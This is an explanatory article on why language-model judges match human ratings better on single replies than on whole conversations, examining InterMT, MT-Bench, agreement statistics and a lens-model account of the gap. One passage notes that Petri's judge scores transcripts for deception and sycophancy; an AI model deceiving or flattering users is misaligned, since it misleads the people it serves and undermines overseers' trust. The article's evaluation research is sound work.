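# Why language-model judges agree with people on single turns more than on whole conversations

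## How language-model judges and people rate turns and whole conversations

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the output of other language models, in place of a human rater. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots before release and to provide the training signal for new models. Tang, Liu and colleagues point out in *RankJudge* (2026) that chatbots mostly work in conversations of several exchanges, but the benchmarks that test judges mostly use isolated replies. InterMT, a 2025 study of multi-turn preference data, reported that judges' ratings matched people's more closely on single turns than on whole conversations.

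Setting up a language-model judge takes little more than a written instruction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a user's question and two anonymous answers and told it to act as an impartial judge. They listed qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. In a variant, they showed it one answer and asked for a rating from 1 to 10.

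Language-model judges are attractive because they cost less than human raters. Zheng and colleagues paid their human raters $20 for every 20 questions. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, annotators took 56.1 minutes on average to rate 60 dialogues. Tang and colleagues measured a cost of $0.0023 per pair of conversations for gemma-4-31b, a judge with openly available weights. The most accurate judge in their test cost more than ten times as much, which is still far below a human wage.

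Some of these ratings are now used to assess model safety. Anthropic has run Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour.

Developers use verdicts to train chatbots in two ways. In the first, they fit a reward model to pairs of replies in which somebody has marked the better one. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, and developers then train the chatbot to raise that number. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the second way, in which a prompted judge replaces the reward model. The judge checks the reply against a list of written criteria, and the training program combines its answers into a reward.

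In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, and the number of validation replies that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts. All the prompts were single-turn, so the reward could not teach the model to behave well over a conversation.

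### Turns, conversations and the long horizon

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A turn-level judgement rates one reply, given the conversation so far, while a conversation-level judgement rates the whole exchange. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds from crowdworkers, using conversations with six messages from each speaker. For turn-level preferences, the worker saw two candidate replies after each message and was asked, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" The conversation continued from the chosen reply. For conversation-level preferences, a worker read two finished conversations and chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length.

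Neither method was best in all cases. Turn-level comparison worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted their context better. Conversation-level comparison did best when the models differed in ways that emerged only over several turns, such as average reply length. Smith and colleagues argue that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of its individual turns, and that faults such as repetition show only over many turns.

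*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), describes a conversation as a sequence in which each reply changes what the user writes next. A reply therefore has value both in itself and through what it leads to. For example, a clarifying question may be rated below a confident answer because it delivers nothing yet, although two turns later it may have saved the user from a solution to the wrong problem. A turn-level rater has the history and can catch a contradiction when it occurs, but can't see what the reply leads to.

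Both kinds of judgement come in two formats. Pointwise scoring gives one item a number on a fixed scale, while pairwise comparison asks which of two items is better. With pairwise comparison, raters don't have to decide what a 7 means, and Smith and colleagues cite evidence that people are less reliable on absolute scales. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The label "conversation-level" also needs checking against the procedure, because a verdict on a whole conversation can be built entirely from judgements of its parts. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), the pairwise judge for audio compared short overlapping snippets, and the conversation with more winning snippets won.

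"Long-horizon", a common term in this literature, can stand for three different things:

- a conversation with many turns;
- a cross-turn property, meaning a quality that exists only between turns, such as consistency or progress towards a goal;
- effects after the conversation ends, such as whether the code still runs next month.

A conversation's length does not determine whether a judge must read its turns together. A judge could rate the answers to forty unrelated trivia questions one at a time, but even two turns can contradict each other. Tang and colleagues build test conversations around flaws of this sort. In one type, the user specifies early on an audience or a topic to avoid, and a later reply violates that instruction while remaining plausible on its own. Later effects are difficult to judge for a different reason, because they depend on off-transcript information, meaning what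 the user knows or later learns that the text does not show. A better reader of transcripts would notice more contradictions but would still not know whether a patient recovered.

### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret, but it can be high even when the judge's scores don't distinguish good conversations from bad ones. For example, if people give the top score to 70 of 100 conversations, a judge that gives every conversation the top score agrees with them 70% of the time.

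Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each score:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

For the judge that always gives the top score, A and C are both 0.70, so κ is 0. A judge that correctly rates 49 of the 70 top conversations and 21 of the 30 others also agrees with people 70% of the time, but its C is 0.53, so its κ is 0.36.

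Raw agreement and κ also diverge in real data. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) compared judges with blinded annotators on whether a generated user message was a genuine follow-up. A small judge agreed with people on 79.0% of a sample drawn at natural frequencies, with a κ of 0.354. A larger judge agreed with people on 77.0% of a sample with many hard cases, with a κ of 0.481. Solving the formula for C gives chance agreement of about 67% in the natural sample and 56% in the hard one, which is why the larger judge had a higher κ despite lower raw agreement.

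For ratings on scales with several ordered steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using assistants, reports an unweighted κ of 0.68 between judge and people on whether the assistant completed its task, and a weighted κ of 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. Because weighting changes the scale of κ, the difference between these two values has no simple interpretation.

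Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. A judge that scores every conversation two points above the human rating has a perfect correlation on both measures but zero exact agreement. For the judge that always gives the top score, neither correlation is defined, because its scores do not vary. Noise in the human ratings also lowers correlations, but statisticians have ways to correct for it.

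Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that people preferred. Guessing yields 50%, or about 33% if the judge can also call a tie. A judge that is good at picking the better of two items may not be good at scoring them. When Tang and colleagues ranked judges on pairwise comparison and again on scoring from 1 to 10, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.809.

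These numbers are hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other on the same task. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) reports κ of 0.68 between GPT-5 and human annotators on 37 conversations, slightly above the 0.65 the annotators reached among themselves. The ceiling also varies from item to item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn, and the judge matched their most common label more often when more of the five agreed.

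A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another, as Zheng and colleagues explain. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). Because a judge can exceed the agreement between individuals by siding with the majority, the stricter limit is how often a person agrees with the human majority. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), two judges matched the majority of five experts on 89.3% and 85.0% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another on 77–88%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the majority vote of five experts is more stable than the vote of one.

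### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise choices have to become numbers before anyone can build a leaderboard or a reward model from them. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength θ and makes the chance of winning equal to the item's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = θA / (θA + θB)

An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns the formula into

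P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

so that only the difference between the scores counts. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a leaderboard there is one score per chatbot. For a reward model the score is the output of the network, and training adjusts the network until the preferred reply in each pair tends to receive the higher number. The formula applies equally to two replies after the same history and to two complete conversations.

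The model has two limitations that carry over to anything trained with it. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores can rank two conversations without showing whether either was good. The model also assumes a single scale, so no set of scores can reproduce people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they attend to a different quality in each pair.

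### MT-Bench

LLM judges became standard after the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, whose headline finding was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The conversations came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a prepared follow-up, in areas from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Zheng and colleagues reported the two turns separately:

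| Agreement between | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, ties excluded | 85% | 85% |
| Two people, ties excluded | 81% | 82% |
| A person and the human majority, ties excluded | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-4 and a person, ties included | 66% | 66% |
| Two people, ties included | 63% | 67% |

The figure of over 80% excludes all ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the study counted as ties. These exclusions left 859 of 1,343 votes on the first turn. If random guessing sets the chance level, 85% agreement without ties gives a kappa of about 0.70, and 66% with ties gives about 0.49. The mix of models also raised agreement, which ran from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant.

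The table gives no good evidence that GPT-4 did worse on second turns. With ties included, its agreement goes from three points above the human figure to one point below, but the human figure rests on only about 700 votes a turn, so a shift of that size could easily be chance. The second column also doesn't test how well GPT-4 judges whole conversations. Zheng and colleagues showed it both conversations in full, after finding that it lost track of earlier answers when they split the turns into separate prompts, but they told it to focus on the second question. GPT-4 was therefore judging one reply in context. The follow-up question was also the same whatever a model had answered first, so a model could not steer the conversation well or badly.

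MT-Bench conversations had two turns, while Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of a tool Anthropic started, gives its judge conversations of up to 30 turns by default.

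## The 2025 study that reported the gap

The finding that judges do better on turns than on whole conversations comes from *InterMT* (2025), a dataset in which people rated both. Chen, Hong and colleagues, from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built 52,600 conversations that mix text and images, about 42% of which have five turns or more. They employed 30 full-time annotators and collected 32,459 sets of preference annotations. They then had six AI models rate some of the same material and concluded that the models judged turns more accurately than conversations. Their tables support this conclusion when the models gave scores on a fixed scale, but not when they chose between two items.

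### Conversations written by models

To create these conversations, Chen and colleagues turned 100,000 examples of text paired with images, mostly from public datasets, into 15,604 opening questions that seemed likely to lead to a longer exchange. A model, not a person, then played a curious user who asked follow-up questions, and other models answered. The answers could contain images that the models generated, edited or found on the web.

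In each round, the models proposed ten follow-up questions and at least ten answers to every question that survived a first selection. The software usually kept one to three questions and two to four answers to each. Because every answer could lead to new questions, each opening question grew into a tree. If round i keeps Mᵢ questions and Nᵢ answers to each, the number of different conversations after n rounds is

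(M₁ × N₁) × (M₂ × N₂) × … × (Mₙ × Nₙ)

For example, two questions with three answers each produce 6 conversations after one round and 216 after three. The software then removed conversations with irrelevant images or follow-up questions that strayed too far from the topic. The remaining conversations contain 5.33 images on average.

Two conversations from the same tree start with the same question and have passed the same filters, so they may differ little in quality. Small differences make pairwise comparison difficult, as it was for GPT-4 with the closely matched models in MT-Bench.

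The annotators and the judges saw only the transcripts, and the conversations had no real user, so the gap in this study can't come from something only the user knew. Three of the judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models that wrote the conversations. A bias toward their own style would lower their agreement with people, but there is no obvious reason it would do so more on whole conversations than on single turns.

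### How people rated them

The annotators scored nine qualities from 0 to 3. Four of them, labelled L1 to L4, apply to a single turn:

- whether the text matches the images (L1);
- whether the images look natural and free of distortion (L2);
- whether the reply follows from the conversation so far (L3);
- whether the text is clear and correct (L4).

The other five, G1 to G5, apply to the whole conversation:

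- whether the assistant keeps track of the context (G1);
- whether it gives the user everything they asked for (G2);
- whether it takes the crucial steps in a sensible order (G3);
- whether text and images match throughout (G4);
- whether the images keep a consistent style (G5).

Written criteria define each score. The context score is 0 if the assistant ignores or contradicts what came before, 1 if it remembers only part of it, 2 if there are occasional minor inconsistencies, and 3 if it loses nothing. The style score has two special cases, −1 if the task required an image and the assistant produced none, and an automatic 3 if only one turn contains an image.

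People and judges did not perform the same task at the conversation level, which is a weakness of the study. Annotators first scored each turn and picked the better of two turns. They then scored the complete conversations and chose between them, and the instructions told them to base these decisions on their turn ratings. A person's rating of a conversation is therefore partly a summary of their own turn ratings. The judges received separate prompts for turns and conversations, with no earlier turn scores to build on.

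This could have widened or narrowed the gap. An average of several turn scores contains less random error than a single score, which should make it easier for a judge to match. But annotators may have carried small errors or personal habits from their turn scores into their conversation scores, and a judge could not reproduce those. Either way, the conversation scores are not an independent human opinion about properties that span several turns.

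People agreed with each other in 83% to 86% of cases on the turn qualities (84.8% on average) and in 81% to 84% on the conversation qualities (82.2% on average). Conversations were thus slightly harder for people to judge too.

These figures probably overstate how well people agree in general. Reviewers sent annotations with low consistency back to be redone, and the guidelines classed some questions as ungradable, including creative writing and anything beyond the annotator's knowledge. Written explanations of the scores also raised agreement. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 5 to 10 percentage points, but their table shows gains of 4.6, 4.4 and 1.7 points on the three qualities for which it gives agreement both with and without explanations. The table doesn't specify whether agreement means the same score or the same preference, so its figures are only a rough upper limit for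 the judges.

### What the judges did

The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for newer models. Chen and colleagues first posted the study in May 2025, and the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same judges and main results.

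Each judge read the conversation along with the annotators' written criteria. Chen and colleagues ran every judge twice, once asking for scores alone and once asking for a reason with each score, which makes 12 settings. For pairwise comparison they reported ten settings, without Gemini 2.0 Flash, and did not allow ties. The ranges below cover the averages of all the settings:

| Measure | Turns | Whole conversations | Settings in which turns come out ahead |
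|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.18–0.24 | 0.09–0.19 | 12 of 12 |
| Same score as the human rating | 61–67% | 51–57% | 12 of 12 |
| Same choice as people between two items | 50–54% | 51–55% | 5 of 10 |

The correlation is higher for turns than for conversations in every setting, but it is low for both, averaging 0.21 for turns and 0.15 for conversations. Squaring these averages shows that a straight-line relation with the judges' scores accounts for only about 4% of the variation in human scores for turns and 2% for conversations. The difference between the two correlations ranges from 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.10 for GPT-4.1, both without reasons.

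The gap disappears in pairwise comparison, where the judges chose the same item as people 52.7% of the time for turns and 52.5% for conversations, barely better than guessing. This is weak evidence that judges are equally good at both tasks, because accuracy so close to chance on turns has little room to fall on conversations. But the general claim that judges are more accurate on turns rests only on the scoring results, and the pairwise results contradict it.

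The conversation-level test was also small. All 20 figures for exact agreement from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are, to three decimals, multiples of 1/248, which suggests that these judges scored 248 conversations. With that many, a correlation of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the average gap between turns and conversations. Averaging over five qualities reduces the error somewhat. All 12 settings show a gap in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent tests, because Chen and colleagues compared them all with the same human ratings. If those ratings were unusually hard to predict, every judge would have agreed with them less.

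The same arithmetic suggests that the comparison of conversations used 300 pairs. With that many pairs, coin tosses would match people's choices between 44% and 56% of the time in 19 out of 20 attempts, and most of the judges' results for individual qualities fall within that range.

Chen and colleagues state that every correlation in their table is statistically significant (p < 0.05). This can't be right, because one of the values is −0.001, and a correlation that small would need nearly four million conversations to reach significance, far more than the dataset contains.

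### How much one quality contributes

The difference of about ten percentage points in exact agreement looks more convincing than the difference in correlation, but much of it comes from a single quality. The next table averages the figures for each quality over all the judge settings:

| Quality | Correlation | Same score | Same choice in pairs | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turns** | | | | |
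| Text matches images (L1) | 0.30 | 41% | 54% | 83% |
| Image quality (L2) | 0.08 | 61% | 55% | 84% |
| Fits the context (L3) | 0.25 | 78% | 51% | 86% |
| Text quality (L4) | 0.21 | 75% | 51% | 86% |
| **Conversations** | | | | |
| Keeps the context (G1) | 0.19 | 69% | 54% | 82% |
| Helpful and complete (G2) | 0.19 | 57% | 52% | 81% |
| Crucial steps (G3) | 0.15 | 61% | 52% | 84% |
| Text matches images (G4) | 0.15 | 13% | 53% | 81% |
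| Consistent style (G5) | 0.05 | 67% | 52% | 83% |

The judges gave the same score as people in only 13% of cases when rating whether text and images match over the whole conversation, with a range of 5% to 30% across individual settings. A judge that picked one of the four scores at random would match people 25% of the time. To fall so far below that, the judges must have differed from people consistently, for example by giving a 3 where people gave a 2. Their correlation with people was about average for a conversation-level quality, so they were no worse than usual at telling good conversations from bad ones.

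When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to give reasons, its agreement with people on this quality rose from 9% to 30%, but its correlation with them fell from 0.25 to 0.20. It matched people's scores more often but was no better at telling conversations apart. The published tables don't show the cause of the mismatch. The judges may have read the criteria differently from the annotators, or the software may have passed images to the judges incorrectly.

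Without this quality, the gap in exact agreement disappears. When GPT-4o scores without giving reasons, its agreement on conversations rises from 52.9% to 64.8%, slightly above its 63.9% on turns. Across all 12 settings, agreement averages 63.6% for both conversations and turns, and it is higher on turns in only seven.

However, it isn't fair to remove the match between text and images only from the conversation scores, because it is also the quality with the lowest agreement on turns. When it is removed from both, the gap returns. GPT-4o then agrees with people on 71.9% of turn scores and 64.8% of conversation scores. Averaged over all settings, agreement is 71.1% for turns and 63.6% for conversations, and it is higher for turns in every setting. The gap in exact agreement therefore doesn't depend on this quality alone, but the choice of qualities to average affects how large the gap is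 and even whether it appears.

The correlation gap depends less on which qualities are included. Leaving out the conversation-level match between text and images changes the average correlation for conversations by less than 0.01. Leaving out consistent style, which has the lowest correlation at 0.05, raises that average from 0.15 to 0.17, still below the 0.21 for turns.

### The same quality at both levels

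We can't tell from averages over different qualities whether whole conversations are harder to judge than single turns. For example, annotators rated the clarity of the text only on turns and completeness only on conversations, so a gap between the averages might mean that clarity is easier to judge than completeness. Two pairs of qualities allow a closer comparison, because annotators rated nearly the same thing on both turns and conversations.

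For the match between text and images, the correlation between judges' and people's scores falls from 0.30 on single turns to 0.15 on whole conversations, and exact agreement falls from 41% to 13%. Both measures are higher for turns in all 12 settings. Agreement between people falls by only about two points, so disagreement among the annotators seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. The fall in exact agreement is hard to interpret because people and judges consistently used the scale differently, but a constant difference in scores would not lower the correlation.

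The gap is smaller for context scores. Exact agreement falls from 78% for turns to 69% for conversations, and is again lower for conversations in every setting. Correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and is higher for turns in ten of the 12 settings. Part of the fall in exact agreement may occur because a conversation has more chances to fail. If each reply had a 10% chance of contradicting an earlier one, 90% of replies would deserve full marks, but only about 59% of five-turn conversations would be free of contradictions. A judge that gave everything full marks would then match people far more often on turns. But giving everything full marks would not improve correlation, which is also lower for conversations.

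Pairwise comparison gives the opposite result for context. The judges picked the same item as people in 51% of pairs of turns and 54% of pairs of conversations, and agreement was higher for conversations in all ten settings. The difference is small and could be chance, since all the settings again share the same human choices, but it is as consistent across judges as the gap in scoring. Two complete conversations may differ more than two replies do, making it easier to see which one keeps track of the context better. For the match between text and images, the pairwise figures are 54% for turns and 53% for conversations.

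These comparisons support a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues make. When early-2025 judges scored the same quality at both levels, their scores followed people's more closely on single turns than on whole conversations. The judges showed no such advantage on turns when they chose between two items.

### Why the judges did badly

Chen and colleagues suspect that the judges were guessing common scores instead of noticing differences in quality. They note that the judges often gave the same score as people even though the correlations were low. The figures for consistent style fit this suspicion. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 matched people on exactly 68.1% of conversations in all four of their settings, while their correlations with people were between 0.05 and 0.07. Both models probably gave almost every conversation the same score, which matched 68.1% of the human ratings.

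This kind of guessing works because human scores tend to be high. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *InterMT* page, human ratings from the dataset average 2.20 and 2.18 out of 3 for the two unnamed subjects, over 12,557 items.

Chen and colleagues also report that judges tend to give whole conversations higher scores, which they call high-score bias. If a judge gives nearly every conversation a 3, there is little variation left to correlate with human scores. This could produce a gap in scoring but not in pairwise comparison, where the judge must choose one of two conversations even if it would give both a 3. The results have this pattern, but the judges performed poorly on pairs of any kind, which makes the explanation hard to confirm.

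The third fault they describe is position bias, which affects pairwise comparison. Some judges favoured the item in a particular position, such as the first. If people prefer the first item in half the pairs, a judge that always picks it will be right half the time. Strong position bias would therefore bring accuracy down to about 50% for both turns and conversations, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found.

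### Asking for reasons

A judge that has to justify a score might read the conversation more carefully. For whole conversations, asking for reasons raised the average correlation from 0.13 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 gained the most, both rising from 0.12 to 0.19. For single turns, the average stayed at 0.21. The gap in correlation therefore shrank by about a third, but a change of this size is within the margin of error for so few conversations.

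They did not help with pairwise comparison. Accuracy on conversations fell from 53.0% to 52.0%, and accuracy on turns barely changed. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did not do clearly better than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judges going through the written criteria one at a time, whereas people looked for particular flaws in the replies. A judge that works this way can miss, for instance, that the sofa in the third image has changed colour.

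### Identifying the crucial steps

The judges did much better when they could answer in words. In this test, a judge read a conversation, identified the steps that mattered for the user's original task and decided whether the assistant had completed that task. In the annotators' example, an assistant teaching someone to draw a cat should begin with the outline, then refine the face and proportions, and add the colour last. Chen and colleagues report a score of 4.38 out of 5 and call it near-human performance.

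GPT-4o assigned these scores by comparing each answer with a reference based on explanations from human annotators. An answer at least as good as the reference got a 5, and one that was mostly correct with minor problems got a 4. Three human experts reviewed each grade, and Chen and colleagues kept only those on which the experts agreed sufficiently. This check makes the result more credible, but GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, and discarding disputed grades may have removed the hardest cases.

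The score of 4.38 can't be compared directly with the correlations, even though one of the conversation-level qualities also concerns crucial steps. On that quality, the judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.15 with people's. The highest was 0.35, for o4-mini when it gave reasons with its scores, compared with 0.12 when it gave scores alone. A judge may describe the steps correctly and still disagree with people about whether a missing step deserves a 1 or a 2. GPT-4o may also give a high score to a judge's answer that resembles the reference but misses the fault that lowered the human score.

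The models that were best at identifying crucial steps usually assessed each turn before judging the whole conversation, as the human annotators did. Models with lower scores tended to give a general impression of the conversation without going through its turns.

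## Three explanations of the gap

InterMT's judges agreed with people more on single turns than on whole conversations. They may have lost track of what happened across turns. They may also have read the conversations correctly but weighed them differently from people, or lacked information that people had. Or they may have judged both equally well, and people's ratings of whole conversations may be harder to predict. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies.

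### Judges lose track of the conversation

According to the tracking explanation, judges assess each reply well but miss how the replies relate to each other. Shil and Samui (2026) take this view in *SKG-Eval*, arguing that a judge receives the conversation as one long text and has to infer what the assistant has already claimed or promised. A fluent, relevant reply can then look good even if it contradicts something the assistant said two turns earlier. Other faults of this kind include replacing one number with another, drifting off topic and dropping a constraint without saying so.

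Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant, mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. A recipe with almonds answers his last message well but ignores the allergy. They found that judges agreed poorly with people when the judges had to work from the full conversation. They suggest this may be because the leading models of the time, when tested as assistants, failed more than half of the same conversations. A model that misses details like the allergy when writing a reply may also miss them when judging one.

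A judge might know a rule and still not apply it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found that a model can state a rule correctly when asked and break it one turn later. Judging should be easier than writing, since the judge only has to recognise a mistake. But it still has to connect a recipe with an allergy the user mentioned earlier.

The tracking explanation must also account for why judges do better on single turns, because a turn-level judge needs the history too. One possible reason is that judging a whole conversation takes more comparisons. In a five-turn conversation, a judge compares the last reply with four earlier turns, but to judge the whole conversation it has to compare every turn with every other, which makes 10 comparisons. For 30 turns, the numbers are 29 and 435. If this is the reason, the gap should widen as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that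 models acting as assistants followed instructions less accurately in longer conversations, even when there was only one instruction to follow.

### People weigh turns differently and know more

A judge can detect every fault and still weigh them differently from people. People may care most about whether they got what they came for, the worst moment, or the ending. *Soda-Eval* (2024) recommends using the lowest turn score instead of the average, on the grounds that a dialogue with a critical error can't be good. But this rule is crude, and gave most of the paper's dialogues a score of 2.

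The idea that a verdict depends on weights predates language-model judges. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discusses two telephone systems for train timetables. One asked callers to confirm each detail and succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long. Which system is better depends on how much callers value speed. Walker and colleagues modelled user satisfaction as a weighted combination of task success and drawbacks such as length, and proposed estimating the weights from users' ratings. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only task success and the number of repetitions had a significant effect. A judge that gave most weight to politeness would disagree with such users even if it interpreted the conversation correctly.

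Users also know things that the transcript doesn't show. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, used a model to play the user and told it everything the user needed. The simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better than those of a judge outside the conversation.

But users also know more than the judge when they rate single replies. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 participants rated individual replies in their own conversations, and private preferences can affect those ratings. Missing information can only explain the gap if it matters more for whole conversations. That is plausible, because a reader can see whether a reply is clear but often can't see whether the user got what they needed. Missing information can't explain the gap in InterMT, which had no real users.

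### Ratings of whole conversations are less reliable

Even a perfect judge will correlate poorly with noisy ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that an ideal judge's expected correlation with the ratings is at most the square root of their reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items.

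*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) estimated this reliability for people who read other users' conversations. For a single rater, it was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the system seemed. The expected correlation between an ideal judge's scores and one rater's is therefore at most 0.55 and 0.35, respectively. Combining several raters' scores raised reliability to 0.69 and 0.41, and these limits to 0.83 and 0.64.

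Conversation-level ratings are likely to be noisier, partly because raters have more to weigh. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research showing that people's judgements become less consistent as the number of cues grows. The questions are also often vaguer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. For example, a "helpful" conversation might be one that was useful throughout or one that solved the problem in the end.

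Conversation-level ratings are also scarcer, since a five-turn conversation provides five turn ratings but only one overall rating. If the ratings are independent, having a fifth as many makes the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide. This makes a gap more likely to appear by chance, though it doesn't lower agreement on average.

Low agreement may therefore be weak evidence about the judge's quality. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two judges compared pairs of whole dialogues and agreed with human annotators in 59% of ratings on average, while the annotators agreed with each other in only 47%. But this doesn't prove the judges were good. *Beyond correlation* (2024) notes that when two people disagree, even a random third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, so noisy ratings can make a poor judge look as good as a person.

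Ratings of whole conversations aren't always less reliable than ratings of single turns, which weakens the measurement explanation. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), annotators' scores correlated at 0.57 for the overall impression of a dialogue but only 0.39 for how interesting a single turn was. In InterMT, people agreed with each other almost as often on conversations as on turns. Chen and colleagues describe conversation-level preferences as more stable than turn-level ones because they reflect what a user wants overall.

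### A model of a verdict

All three explanations fit into one simple model. Let H be a person's verdict on a conversation with n turns:

H = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ + c + u + e

Each q is the quality of a turn, read in context, and each w is the weight the person gives it. The term c covers cross-turn properties that the turn ratings leave out, such as steady progress towards a goal. Off-transcript information is u, and e is noise, such as a rater's lapse of attention. The judge's verdict J has the same form, with its own version of each term:

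J = w′₁q′₁ + w′₂q′₂ + … + w′ₙq′ₙ + c′ + u′ + e′

| Term | What can go wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn quality (q) | The judge overlooks that a reply breaks an earlier constraint | Tracking |
| Cross-turn properties (c) | The judge doesn't notice that the conversation is going in circles | Tracking |
| Weights (w) | The judge counts all turns equally, but the person cares most about the last | Weighting |
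| Off-transcript information (u) | The judge has to guess what the user knows | Information |
| Noise (e) | The person's score contains random error that no judge could predict | Measurement |

Psychologists use a similar pair of weighted sums, called the lens model after the work of Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe a study in which physicians examined biopsy slides and estimated how long cancer patients would live. One sum predicts the patient's actual survival from features of the slide, and the other predicts the physician's estimate. Here, the person's verdict takes the place of survival, and the judge takes the place of the physician. The correlation between the two verdicts is then, in the form given by Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental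 principle explained*:

r = G × R_H × R_J + C × √((1 − R_H²)(1 − R_J²))

R_H measures how well the visible features of the conversation predict the person's verdict, and R_J does the same for the judge. G is the correlation between these two predictions. C is the correlation between the parts of the verdicts that the features don't predict. C is usually small, averaging 0.08 in earlier research that Kaufmann and colleagues cite.

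For example, if G is 0.8, R_H is 0.5, R_J is 0.9 and C is 0, the correlation is 0.36. Perfectly matched predictions would raise it to 0.45. But as long as C is 0, no judge can reach a correlation above 0.5, because the visible features predict the person's verdict only that well.

A low correlation can't show which explanation is right. Poor tracking and wrong weights both lower G, and a judge that overlooks contradictions gives the same scores as one that notices them but gives them no weight. Off-transcript information and noise both lower R_H.

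The model is a simplification because a weighted sum lets enough good replies make up for any mistake, whereas one serious error may ruin a real conversation. Scholten and colleagues describe a similar criticism of the lens model, that people often decide based on one important cue instead of weighing them all. But they also report that weighted sums describe people's judgements well across decades of research.

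### How two different faults lead to the same error

Suppose a user planning a dinner says in the first message that a guest is allergic to nuts. After four turns about the rest of the menu, the user asks for a dessert recipe, which is what they needed most. In conversation A, the first four replies are excellent, but the recipe contains almonds. In conversation B, the first four replies are decent, and the recipe is excellent and nut-free. On a scale from 0 to 3, A's replies score 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 and B's score 2, 2, 2, 2, 3.

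The user gives half the weight to the last reply and splits the rest equally. Leaving out the other terms of the model, the verdicts are:

| Who judges | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| A judge that averages the turns | 2.4 | 2.2 | A |
| A judge that averages the turns and misses the almonds | 3.0 | 2.2 | A |
| A judge that uses the user's weights but misses the almonds | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |

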